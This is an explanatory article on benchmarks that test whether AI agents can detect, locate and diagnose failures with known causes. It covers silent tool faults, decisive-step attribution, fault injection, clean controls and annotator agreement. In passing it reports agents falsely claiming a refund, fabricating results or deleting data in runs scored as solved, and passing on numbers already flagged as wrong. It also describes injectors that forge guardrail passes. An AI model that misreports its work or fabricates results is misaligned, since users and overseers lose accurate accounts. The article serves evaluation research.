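# Benchmarking AI Systems on Known Failures: Can They Detect and Analyse What Went Wrong?

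## What it means for an AI system to detect and analyse its own failures

A failure-analysis benchmark tests AI systems on failures whose causes the testers already know. It measures whether a system notices that something has gone wrong, finds where the problem began and explains it. Most such benchmarks date from 2025 and 2026. They are needed because AI systems now work through long tasks with little supervision, and when a result is wrong, somebody has to work out why from a record that can run to 200 steps. People cannot do that for every run, so developers would like the systems to do it themselves.

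### How the systems work, and how they fail quietly

Almost every system in these tests is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. The model cannot look up a company report or store a note for later by itself, so developers wrap it in ordinary software called a harness. The harness gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. The model and harness together make an agent. Anthropic stresses in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating both together.

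The harness usually gives the model tools (a search engine, a database, a web service) and a memory, and it may split the work among a planner, a writer and a checker that approves the final answer. Each of these is a component, a part that can fail separately from the rest. A component need not be a whole agent; *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term for modules inside a single agent. The harness can fail too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the web, reads files and writes code. In 26 of them the model provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

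While an agent works, the harness records the messages, reasoning, tool calls and results step by step in a trace. Many failures show up only there, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026). A conventional program tends to stop with an error where it breaks, but an agent can carry on to a wrong answer without any error message. A language model writes equally fluent replies from good and bad data, and a wrong number looks like a right one.

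An agent's failure often starts in a tool. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) distinguishes a signalled failure, where the tool's reply reports a timeout or an error, from an unsignalled one, where the reply carries a success status but unusable content. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but slightly mistaken queries to 15 public research databases. Eleven returned a success code with a wrong or incomplete result for at least one of these queries. Some ignored a filter whose name they did not recognise and counted every record, which in the worst case gave a total 691 times too large. The agent's own work can also go wrong without producing an error. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a database query that runs successfully but groups the records by the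 wrong key.

Estimates of the share of failures that are silent, with plausible output and no error signal, are high, though each comes from a particular set of systems. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, puts the share at about 75%. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 84.1% of failed runs in software engineering and computer use ended on a step that looked correct. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed one personal-assistant system in daily use that had 4,286 automated tests. People reading the output caught roughly 70% of its silent failures, while the tests kept passing through most of the incidents.

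### A running example

Suppose a user asks a research agent for a company's revenue in 2025. The run takes eight steps, and four of them matter.

| Step | Component | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Search tool | Returns the company's 2024 report |
| 4 | Memory | Stores the revenue figure without a year |
| 7 | Writer | States the figure as 2025 revenue |
| 8 | Checker | Passes the answer |

No component reports an error, and the number itself is genuine. It belongs to another year.

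The fault, meaning the defect or disturbance that starts a failure, is the out-of-date report at step 3. The symptom, the point at which the failure becomes visible, comes at step 7, when a false sentence first appears. Between those steps, the run carries a number with no year attached, which any later component will use as if it were the figure it needs. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between fault and symptom in 88 real runs. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap was 67% of the run's length. These figures are approximate because a language model, Claude, annotated the runs, and the study reports no check of its agreement with human annotators.

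To detect the failure correctly, a system would have to report that the run failed, because the answer does not give the 2025 revenue. To locate it, the system would have to identify step 3 and the search tool. To diagnose it, the system would have to identify the kind of failure, old data taken for current data, and trace the steps that led to the wrong answer: the search returned the 2024 report, the memory dropped the year that would have exposed the mismatch, the writer took the year from the question, and the checker approved the sentence. "The writer made up the number" would be a wrong diagnosis, although it would seem reasonable to anyone who looked only at step 7.

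### Why two people may blame different steps

Blaming step 3 requires a rule for deciding which step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 annotated failures, provides the usual one. The rule is to blame the decisive step, the one that turned a run that could have succeeded into one that failed. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the run that results from replacing the action at step t with a correct one and letting the later steps follow from it. Step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts.

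Step 3 qualifies because the answer would have been right if the search had returned the 2025 report. But including the year in the memory entry might also have saved the run, and so might a better checker. Choosing the earliest of these points is a convention, and Chen and colleagues use a different one. If a later component is meant to catch a mistake, they consider the run recoverable until that component misses it, which puts the blame on step 8. Rahman and colleagues look for the first mistake in a run, but they judge only the agent's thoughts and actions, given the evidence it had at the time, and not the tools' replies. A reader who works that way might excuse step 3 and pick step 4, where the system discarded a year that was available to it.

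*DeFA* (2026), a method for tracing how one step depends on another, includes a similar run from Who&When. A browsing agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. The method and the human annotators both attribute the failure to step 16, where the agent used the data. But in 37 of their 88 runs, Wang and colleagues traced the error to an earlier step than the one human annotators had labelled decisive. Two careful people can also differ over the revenue example without either having misread it, so a benchmark has to set a rule for which step to blame before it can grade an answer.

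### Noticing a failure is not yet explaining, reporting or repairing it

Detection means saying whether a failure occurred, location means naming the step or component where it began, and diagnosis means naming the kind of failure and explaining its cause. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests each with a separate question on 1,821 recorded runs. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B answered the detection question correctly about 94% of the time. They chose the correct type of failure in 56% and 45% of cases, respectively, even when they were shown the right steps. Both models answered all three questions correctly on fewer than 30% of the runs. The detection score probably overstates their ability, since the researchers picked the runs for the failures they contained and a model that always answered yes would have done well.

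Both models are old by late-2026 standards, but newer ones also often failed to locate mistakes. Rahman and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B. The highest rate of correctly identifying the first mistake was 26.8% for software-engineering runs and 32.3% for computer-use runs.

A system may also find a problem and still not report it. Dip and colleagues planted silent faults in a database service and gave a reviewing model the results of extra queries that exposed the inconsistency. The agents were seven open-weight models, including Llama-4-Maverick and Gemma-3-27B. The reviewer flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but in 77.4% of the runs it flagged, the agents still gave the user the flagged number. In a related test, 70.1% of answers were still wrong after a plain warning. Adding a short instruction that permitted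 the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, although the result ranged from 0% to 59% across models.

Repair means correcting the run, or changing the system so that the failure does not recur. It can succeed without detection, and detection does not guarantee it. The software-engineering agents that Rahman and colleagues studied overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests and error messages redirected them. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks. In the study by Wang and colleagues, an agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 failed runs, but no response in any run fully removed the error. Typically, a new plan changed the next action but left in place the belief that had caused the problem. In the revenue example, asking the writer to try again would probably produce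 the same sentence, because the memory still holds the same figure without a year.

### Three meanings of "its own"

The phrase "its own failures" covers three arrangements. A model may review its answer in the same conversation that produced it, with everything it wrote earlier still in its context. The same model may instead read the trace in a new session, much as an outsider would. Or one component may examine another, as the checker examines the writer. The two components may run on different models, and the failure is the system's "own" only because both belong to it.

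In practice, these arrangements differ mainly in what the reviewer gets to see. When the writer at step 7 is asked whether it is sure, it has a number from memory and no year to contradict it. A fresh reader with the full trace can see the date on the report at step 3. The checker sees whatever the harness passes along, perhaps only the finished sentence. Withholding information can have a large effect. In tests by Chen and colleagues on models of the Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o generation, the share of correctly located steps fell from 30% to 17% when the components' inputs and the background information about the system were removed from the traces.

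*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a fresh session by itself improves a model's review of its work. It planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, including code and technical documents, and scored each form of review by F1, which rewards finding real errors and penalises false alarms. Review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session 27.1%, and a second review in that session 21.7%. The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the fresh session over both, but in the updated analysis its advantage over the single review is no longer statistically significant. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reaches the same result with these data. It is plausible that a model is biased towards what it has already written in a conversation, but this experiment gives that idea only modest support.

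Many systems hand the review to another component, a language model judge that assesses a trace or an answer. This brings a different weakness, because judges tend to take confident closing messages as evidence that the work is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had processed a $686 refund when the database held no record of one.

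### Why the test needs failures with a known cause

Most benchmarks for agents count finished tasks. For a question such as a company's quarterly revenue, Anthropic recommends an exact match against the correct figure. More generally, it advises grading what an agent produced over the path it took, since agents often find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. This is sensible for measuring task success, but it would mark the research agent's answer wrong just as it would if the writer had invented the figure, without distinguishing the two failures. A passing score can also hide failures. Rahman and colleagues found runs scored as solved in which the agent had deleted data or fabricated a result.

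A failure-analysis test uses the same run to measure a different ability, and a good score on one kind of test does not guarantee a good score on the other. An agent might answer every revenue question correctly but be unable to explain another agent's mistake, and a model might explain step 3 perfectly in the trace of a task it could not have completed.

Language models can easily write convincing explanations of a failure, whether or not they are correct. Someone who has not checked may find "the search tool returned an old report" as plausible as "the writer invented the figure". Each failure scenario, a task or recorded run in which something is known to go wrong, therefore comes with a correct explanation to mark the system's answer against. In an injected failure, testers plant the fault themselves at a known place, for instance by replacing the 2025 report with the 2024 one. A natural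 failure arises when the system is running normally, so people have to establish the cause afterwards. For the Who&When dataset, this took three experts about 84 hours in total. The labels for the diagnosis come from taxonomies, which are catalogues of recurring kinds of failure.

The collection also needs clean controls, runs without the failure, because otherwise a system that reported a failure every time would score perfectly on detection. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. The models treated a tool's reply as a problem in 58.8% of runs where the tool returned a well-formed wrong value, but also in 26.8% of runs where nothing was wrong with the call, so the first figure alone would overstate their ability to detect failures. The collection should also be free of surface cues, features that give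 away the correct answer without any diagnosis. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) point out in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. A program that only counted steps could therefore appear to detect failures.

### During the run or after it

The system's task depends on whether it examines a run while it is happening or after it ends. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts analysis after a run with online auditing, in which the auditor sees only the steps so far and must decide at each one whether to let the run continue or raise an alarm. In the revenue example, an online auditor could raise an alarm at step 3 or 4, when the wrong report is in view and there is still time to fetch the right one. But it does not know how the run will end, and the agent might be about to search again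 at step 5. Someone who reads the trace afterwards has all eight steps and knows that the answer was wrong, but by then the user has the false figure, and in other settings a payment may have gone out.

Methods made for one setting do not transfer directly to the other. After-the-fact methods assume that the run failed, which nobody can assume of a run still in progress. Live auditing is also hard to train a model to do. *AgentForesight* reports that a small model trained for it in a single stage ended up answering "safe" at every step.

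Tests given after a task has ended differ in whether the system is told the task's correct answer. The best trace-reading method that Chen and colleagues tried located the decisive step in 30.3% of runs with the answer and 26.1% without it. A reader who knows the true 2025 revenue can see at once that the figure is wrong and look for its source. The user who asked the question doesn't have the true figure, so tests that supply it are a weaker measure of how well a system would catch the mistake in use.

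## Building a set of known failure scenarios

Testers can start with a grid that lists the system's components along one side and kinds of failure along the other. Each cell holds scenarios for one combination, such as a memory component losing a detail, and an empty cell shows a combination the benchmark cannot measure. The grid also helps testers avoid gathering too many examples of common failures, which happens when they collect whatever failures they find.

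### Drawing up the grid

The components come from the system under test. The research agent has a planner, a search tool, a memory, a writer and a checker. The kinds of failure should come from a wider source, because testers who list only the failures they have seen will leave out the ones they missed.

One source of failure scenarios is MAST, a taxonomy that *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced. It groups 14 failure modes of multi-agent systems into three categories. Some come from the system's design, as when an agent repeats a finished step or loses the conversation history. Others come from poor coordination, as when one agent ignores what another has told it. The rest involve checking, as when the run stops too early or a checker approves a wrong result.

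MAST describes how agents behave, so it is of little use for faults such as a slow search engine or a garbled reply from a database. For these, testers can turn to *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces AgentChaosBench, a benchmark built around ten such faults. Tools return errors, respond slowly or send back altered content. Calls repeat or go to the wrong tool. Messages between agents arrive late, time out or reach the wrong agent. An oversized reply fills the model's context, and a guardrail, a check meant to block forbidden requests, lets one through. Testers have to combine lists like these because, as Huo and colleagues point out, no single taxonomy yet covers tools, memory, communication between agents and security.

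Part of the grid for the revenue example could look like this. A dash marks a combination that makes no sense.

| Kind of failure | Search tool | Memory | Writer | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data taken for current | Returns the 2024 report | Keeps the old figure after a newer one arrives | Uses the 2024 figure with the 2025 one in view | Compares the answer with last year's figure |
| Lost detail | Cuts off a table's headings | Stores the figure without a year | Leaves out the currency | Receives the answer without its source |
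| Repeated step (MAST) | Runs the same query again and again | Saves the same entry many times | Rewrites a finished sentence until time runs out | Keeps sending back a correct answer |
| Wrong approval (MAST) | – | – | – | Passes a figure for the wrong year |
| Open error | Times out | Rejects the entry | Returns an empty reply | Crashes, and the harness counts this as approval |

The failed run from the example fits three of these cells, one each for the search tool, the memory and the checker. Testers should file it only under the fault that started it. Otherwise a single run would make three cells look covered.

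The memory cell needs its own scenario. If the search returns the 2025 report and the memory drops the year, the answer is still correct and nothing has failed. The scenario therefore needs a second figure that the system could confuse with the first. For example, the user could ask how revenue changed between 2024 and 2025, and the memory could store both numbers without their years.

The rows can also be too broad. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a system that generates test environments and explains agents' failures in them. The paper compares its groups of failures with a fixed list of eight categories. Two of these categories, "instruction violation" and "verification failure", contained 107 and 102 distinct groups. In one failure, an agent handed a customer over to a human and then skipped the closing actions it was still supposed to take. A handful of cases labelled "instruction violation"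 would probably miss a failure that specific, so a row should describe what goes wrong precisely enough that two people would put the same case in the same row.

### Natural, injected and elicited failures

Testers can fill the cells with natural failures, injected failures, or failures they elicit by giving the system a hard puzzle or attacking it.

Natural failures take the most work to label. For the original Who&When collection, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues gathered from 127 multi-agent systems, experts spent about 27 minutes per failure. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced this work by having three models propose the step where each failure began. They started from 3,222 runs and kept 1,496 failed ones. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 all agreed on 766 of these, and two of the three agreed on another 346. People still had to review the remaining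 384, about a quarter. However, agreement among three models is weaker evidence than a rerun showing that the task would have succeeded with a different action.

Natural failures are realistic because they are mistakes a system actually makes, and if the sample of runs is representative, they also show how often each kind occurs. But benchmark builders can't choose how many natural failures fall in each cell. If a system's memory rarely loses anything, the column for memory loss will stay nearly empty however long the system runs.

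Testers can fill cells on demand by injecting faults, and they know how to label each case because they chose the kind of fault and where to put it. *VERSE* (2026) injected 15 kinds of single-step fault into 297 solved traces and obtained 3,868 valid cases. An earlier pipeline, *AgenTracer* (2025), produced more than 2,000 labelled failures by injecting faults into successful runs and replaying failed ones. Injected cases can test whether a system recognises a given fault at a given place, but they don't measure how common that fault is. A planted mistake may also look different from one that an agent would have made unprompted.

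An elicited failure falls between the two. The tester gives the system a puzzle with a checkable answer, or a web page containing a hostile instruction, and checks whether it fails on its own. The tester knows the trigger and the right answer, but still has to find the step where the system went wrong. Attempts that don't produce a failure also use computing time. In *ProbeAgent*, 347 generated environments led to 1,244 explained failures, or about 3.6 per environment.

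Elicited failures also depend heavily on which system the tester was trying to break. *ProbeAgent* counted how many pairs of agent configurations had at least one group of failures in common. Four of the nine pairs of related configurations did, compared with only 26 of the other 181 pairs. A set elicited from one agent may therefore contain few failures that another agent would produce, although the recorded traces can still be used for diagnosis.

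| Source | Main cost | What the tester knows from the start | What the cases can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Finding the cause afterwards | That the run failed | Which failures occur in use |
| Injected | Building and checking the injector | The fault and its place | Performance on each cell of the grid |
| Elicited | Attempts that produce no failure; finding the step | The trigger and the right answer | Where a system's own reasoning or defences give way |

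Combining sources is sensible, and some datasets already do so. Jin and colleagues describe the dataset released with *AgentForesight* as containing 1,114 failures, some injected and some natural. If a diagnostic system does well on the injected failures in a cell but badly on the natural ones, the injected failures are probably too easy or too artificial.

### Injecting a fault step by step

To inject a fault, testers usually place an interceptor between an agent and something it uses, leaving the agent's own code unchanged. An interceptor is a small program that passes messages through unaltered until a set condition is met, then alters one. Zhang, Li and colleagues put interceptors at the same four kinds of boundary in five applications, including an assistant that writes database queries and a team of agents that writes books.

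| Boundary | What the interceptor does | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and tool | Returns an error, delays or alters the reply, forces repeated calls, or redirects the call | For repeated calls, at least three with the same tool and input |
| Agent and model | Adds an oversized reply to the model's context | Output more than 1.3 times as large as in the clean run |
| Agent and guardrail | Turns a refusal into a pass | A recorded pass for a request that breaks the rules |
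| Agent and agent | Delays the message, lets it time out, or sends it elsewhere | For a redirected message, a different recipient from the clean run |

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the task without any fault and save the trace. This is the clean run.
2. Choose the boundary, the call to disturb and the change to make. In the revenue example, the interceptor waits for the search at step 3 and swaps the 2025 report for the 2024 one.
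3. Run the same task again with the interceptor switched on.
4. When the fault fires, write its type and place to a separate file. The trace itself must not mention it.
5. Compare the two runs to confirm that the fault left its expected sign.
6. Remove anything from the trace that would give the answer away, including labels and folder names that state the type of fault.

The separate file matters because a plan to inject a fault does not guarantee that one occurs. The agent may never make the call that the interceptor targets, or the change may make no difference. If the company had reported the same revenue in both years, swapping the reports would have left the answer correct. For redirected calls, Zhang, Li and colleagues guard against this by requiring the wrong tool to behave differently from the right one. When a case failed the comparison in step 5, they repaired the injector and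 kept the case. Dropping such cases would have biased the set towards faults that are easy to produce and see.

A fault can take effect and still leave little evidence in the trace. A 15-second delay in a tool's reply showed up clearly, with a median difference of 15.0 seconds from the clean run. The same delay between two agents was hard to see because the receiving agent's working time also varied, so the measured difference ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower. A forged guardrail pass on a harmless request looks exactly like a real one, even next to the clean run. A diagnostic system may miss such faults because the evidence isn't there, so testers should check that the trace for each case contains enough evidence to identify the fault.

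Zhang, Li and colleagues ran every agent on one model, Qwen3.5-9B, with random sampling switched off. This makes it easier to attribute a difference between two runs to the fault, but all the traces reflect how one small model responds to faults.

Their labels also record faults, whether or not the task failed. An agent that waits an extra 15 seconds for a search result may still give the right revenue figure. Such a case tests whether a system can detect a disturbance, which is useful to an engineer maintaining the service, but not whether the system can explain a wrong answer.

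### When the injector helps the agent recover

Injected faults also serve to measure how well agents cope. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define fault robustness as

R = min(A_fault / A_0, 1)

where A_0 is the share of tasks an agent completes under normal conditions and A_fault the share it completes when an injector adds faults such as timeouts and error responses. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The cap at 1 means that an agent cannot gain credit for doing better with faults than without.

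The score is simple to compute, but it measures task completion, not diagnosis, and it gives the agent credit for recoveries that other software made. Suppose the search at step 3 times out and the harness repeats it automatically. The agent receives the report as usual, with no sign of the failure, and scores 1. The injector can have the same effect if its rules let a second attempt through or restore the proper reply after a while, because part of the measured recovery then comes from the test's settings.

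So anyone who reports this score should also state how each fault ends. The file of activated faults can record whether the agent, the harness or the injector made the call that succeeded. A second run, with automatic retries switched off and faults that persist until the agent does something different, shows how much the agent recovers without help. Retry settings also affect diagnosis, because retries hidden inside the harness don't appear in the trace as evidence of a fault.

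### Breaking a successful run at one step

An injected fault explains a failure only if the run would otherwise have succeeded. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) builds a large benchmark on this principle. Its pipeline takes a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step, injects one error there and lets the run continue. It keeps the case only if the run now fails.

For the revenue example, the pipeline would start from a run that found the right figure. It would replay steps 1 to 3 with the saved search result, so the agent sees the same 2025 report as before. At step 4, the pipeline might store the 2024 figure from the next column of the same table. If the writer later states that number as 2025 revenue, the case goes into the benchmark with step 4 as its label. If the checker notices the mistake and the final answer is correct, the pipeline discards the case.

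This procedure yielded 12,326 failed traces from tasks in 26 benchmarks, covering text, images and video. Each trace has labels for the agent responsible, the step and the kind of error. Jin and colleagues count 18 kinds of error, while the dataset's Hugging Face page, *whowhen pro*, lists 17. They range from misreading an image or a number to drifting from the goal, stopping too early and relying too much on another agent. Unlike the faults in AgentChaosBench, nearly all of these errors come from an agent rather than its surroundings, so the two sets cover different kinds of failure.

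Jin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 1,251 of the text traces. It named the right step 33.3% of the time when it read the whole trace at once and 63.6% when it went through the steps in order. Random guessing scores as high as 25.7% because the text traces are short, with an average of 5.9 steps by the model and only three in the coding tasks. Some of Luna's scores may also come from surface cues, which *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found within the text of single steps.

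The method's great advantage is that it produces both of the runs compared in the definition of a decisive step: a failed run with the error and a successful run without it. But agents behave differently from run to run, so a run can fail after the injection for an unrelated reason. Suppose an agent normally succeeds in 80% of attempts from a certain step onwards. If an injected "error" had no effect, the run would still fail 20% of the time, and the pipeline would keep those cases with a false label.

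Testers can check whether an injected error caused a failure by replaying the same opening steps several times, each time continuing with the original action. If those runs fail nearly as often as the runs with the injected error, the error was not the cause. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method called ReplayRCA that makes this kind of comparison, with the original action serving as a placebo. It also reports that Who&When Pro uses saved tool replies and checks on browser replays. Without such measures, a tester could blame the injected error for the effects of a website changing between the first run and the replay.

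Keeping only the runs whose outcome flips also leaves out every mistake that an agent caught in time. Such mistakes are common in ordinary work, and a system that can distinguish a corrected mistake from one that causes a failure is more useful than a system that flags both. To measure this ability, a benchmark should keep some of the discarded runs and label them as containing an error but no failure.

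### Turning a failure from real use into a repeatable test

Real failures reach testers in an inconvenient form. The user's files have changed since, the request may contain private information, and a second attempt may succeed. Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, propose a way of converting them. CoArena is a public arena in which two agents carry out the same user's task at the same time on identical virtual desktops, and people vote on the results without knowing which agent produced which. When a run fails, the conversion has these steps:

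1. Capture the actions and screenshots, along with a snapshot of the desktop from before the first action.
2. Redact personal data from the instruction, the screenshots and anything the agent typed. If some cannot be removed, abandon the case.
3. Build a test from the snapshot, the redacted instruction and a grader, a program that marks the result.
4. Reproduce the failure by replaying the failed run in the new test. The grader must reject it.
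5. Validate the grader with a reference run that did the task properly. The grader must accept it.
6. Publish the test only if it passes both checks.

If the failed run passes on replay, the failure depended on something that the snapshot did not preserve, or the grader is too lenient. If the reference run is rejected when replayed, the grader may be marking every run as failed. Because both replays come after redaction, they can also reveal that the removed data was part of the cause. For example, an agent that confused two customers with the same surname may no longer do so once both names are gone.

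In the arena, two agents attempt the same task. If one fails and the other agent's answer is correct, the other agent's final state can supply both the reference and the grader. If both fail, somebody has to produce a correct run first.

Kovuru and Jannu give an illustrative example in which the conversion takes about 22 minutes, 16 of them for the two replays, but they report no measurements from a working system. The hardest part in practice may be dealing with public websites, which the virtual desktops can reach but a snapshot of the desktop does not freeze. In the revenue example, a search run a week later might return the 2025 report, and the failure would disappear. Saving the tool replies along with the desktop would prevent this.

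The resulting test checks whether an agent completes the task, and the proposal is meant for training agents, not for testing how well they diagnose failures. A benchmark for failure analysis can reuse the captured trace, but someone still has to establish where the failure began.

### Clean controls

Each faulty scenario should have a clean counterpart that resembles it as closely as possible, because results from faulty runs alone can be misleading. AgentChaosBench pairs every faulty run with a clean run of the same input. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model tested, listed context overflow among its top three guesses in 8 of the 25 cases where that was the fault, more often than any other model. But it also named context overflow in many other cases, and it recognised only 1 of the 25 clean runs as clean.

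False alarms matter more in use than in a test, because most runs of a working system do not fail. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrongly flagged 3 of the 25 clean runs, or 12%. If 50 out of 1,000 runs failed, a system with that error rate would raise 114 false alarms on the other 950, more than twice the number of real failures.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has built a large benchmark around such controls for the related task of finding security flaws in code. According to Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*, the Deception Benchmark has 14,822 samples, of which 9,695 count towards the score. In 6,988 of the scored samples, the answer depends on the code alone. Their vulnerable and safe versions differ by a small change, and both may look dangerous, but an attacker can exploit only one. In the other 2,707, the answer also depends on where the code runs. For instance, a network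 rule may block an attack that the code alone would allow.

AWS publishes the samples but withholds the labels, so developers must submit their answers for scoring. It also mixes in the 5,127 unscored samples without marking them, which makes it harder to tune a model to the scored ones. Several reviewers check each label independently, and people settle the remaining disputes. Samples without agreement move to the unscored group. These precautions would also suit a set of agent failures, since a "clean" label can be wrong too.

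AWS tested twelve models. When asked whether code was vulnerable, they found nearly all the real flaws but also flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe samples. Asking them to prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw cut false alarms by 17 to 74 percentage points, but they then missed between 7% and 44% of the real flaws. No model got both kinds of error below 10%. These rates probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary code, because AWS made samples harder when leading models got them right and excluded the easy ones. The models also had to answer in one go, without tools.

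In the revenue example, the simplest matched control is the same run with the 2025 report in place of the 2024 one. A harder control contains the 2024 report but no failure. Either the search returns that report because the user asked about 2024, or the agent receives it, notices the date and searches again. A system that flags every old report will wrongly flag both of these harder controls.

Testers should also check their clean runs for mistakes, since a run can contain a mistake and still reach the correct final answer. *AgentForesight* selected 1,162 successful runs for its dataset, requiring each to have a correct outcome, no technical faults in execution and steps that followed sensibly from one another. It also keeps each successful run and its variants with injected faults together in either the training or the test data. Otherwise a model could recognise a faulty run in the test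 by comparing it with the clean version it saw in training.

### How many cases each cell needs

Huo and colleagues note that there is no accepted standard for when a set of agent tests is large enough. Developers use their own judgement to decide which unusual cases to cover and how many failures to tolerate. AgentChaosBench has five cases for each combination of application and fault, or 25 for each type of fault, and 275 in total including the clean runs.

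Five cases are enough to check whether an injector works and to reveal a type of fault that a system always misses, but too few to assess a system that succeeds occasionally. A system that diagnoses a fault 20% of the time will miss all five cases about one time in three. With 25 cases, the chance of missing them all falls below 1%. A score of 50% on 25 cases still has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way, and halving that takes about 100 cases.

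A reasonable plan is to start with five cases in every usable cell, then raise that to 25 where the system sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The hundred or so cases needed to compare two good systems are worth building only in cells where the comparison will affect a decision or a missed failure would do serious harm. The revenue grid has 17 usable cells, so it would need 85 scenarios at five cases per cell, 425 at 25, and 1,700 at 100.

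These figures assume that the cases are independent. A hundred questions about company revenue, each with last year's report swapped in at step 3, are nearly the same case repeated a hundred times. Ten different tasks in which outdated data causes errors would probably reveal more about a system than ninety more companies. A benchmark also needs enough clean controls. AgentChaosBench uses 25 as references for all 250 faulty runs, so each false alarm changes the measured false-alarm rate by four percentage points.

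## Establishing where and why each failure began

Testers can determine the correct answer for a failure scenario in three ways. They can have experts read and label the trace, inject a fault and use its location as the label, or re-run the system from intermediate steps and measure where its chance of success fell. These methods often give different answers, partly because people mean different things by the step where a failure "began".

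### What the usual definition leaves open

In most benchmarks, the target is the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Which step qualifies depends on what happens after the correction. In the original definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Jin and colleagues instead let the system continue by itself from the corrected step.

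The difference matters when a run contains two serious mistakes. Suppose the writer in the revenue example also confuses millions with billions. The answer would then have been wrong even if the search at step 3 had returned the 2025 report. If the system continues by itself after a correction, no single correction saves the run, so no step is decisive. Under the original version, step 3 is decisive because the writer's mistake is corrected too. Read literally, that version makes even a harmless early mistake decisive, since correcting everything after it would also save the run.

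Annotators can choose a step that did no lasting damage. *AgentRx* (2026), a study of diagnosing failures from traces, re-examines a Who&When run in which the failure is labelled as step 3, where a browsing agent could not open the documents it needed. The coordinating agent found another way to proceed, so the task could still have succeeded. *AgentRx* places the key failure later, when a file-handling agent saved a file to the wrong path and the rest of the run relied on data that did not exist.

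Agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next. If the memory entry at step 4 had included the year, the writer might have noticed the mismatch and asked for a new search, or it might have ignored the year. Suppose it would notice in six attempts out of ten. The correction would then save the run 60% of the time, but the definition requires a yes or no answer.

When several steps could be responsible for a failure, testers can label every step that contributed instead of only the earliest. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) does this for failed runs from MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark. Its annotators treat several differently worded searches as normal exploration, but if an agent repeats a query that has already failed, they mark every repeat. They still have to judge which steps did meaningful harm.

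### How far experts agree

For the Who&When dataset, three experts each labelled a third of the runs and marked the labels they were unsure about, which made up 15% to 30% of each expert's total. The group discussed these cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. Chen and colleagues measured agreement before any discussion, using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Their experts reached 0.72 on the component responsible and 0.64 on the step. Users of a dataset can't tell from a single agreed label how much the experts disagreed before discussion.

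MP-Bench, introduced in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), keeps annotators' disagreements about which steps caused a failure. It contains 289 traces from multi-agent systems: 169 from Magentic-One, averaging 33 steps, and 120 from automatically generated teams, averaging eight. The researchers hired three experts with at least five years' experience in AI, after interviewing them and reviewing trial annotations. Each expert read every trace independently and marked all the steps that helped cause the failure, giving a reason and describing what the agent should have done. The annotation took about 346 hours in total.

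Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked only 16.2%. Two experts marked another 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. Disagreement between experts reached about 60%. In and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different ideas of how the task should have gone. For example, one expert may expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

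That is plausible, but these experts also had no rule for choosing between steps and could mark as many as they liked, so some of the disagreement may be only because some experts marked steps more readily than others.

MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many experts marked them. If all three experts had marked step 4 in the revenue example, two had marked step 8 and one had marked step 7, the correct answer would be the list 4, 8, 7. A model's list comes from several separate attempts, usually three, and scores higher when the widely marked steps are near the top. On a scale where 1 matches the experts' order, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One traces and 0.79 on the shorter ones. Random lists scored 0.13 and 0.31.

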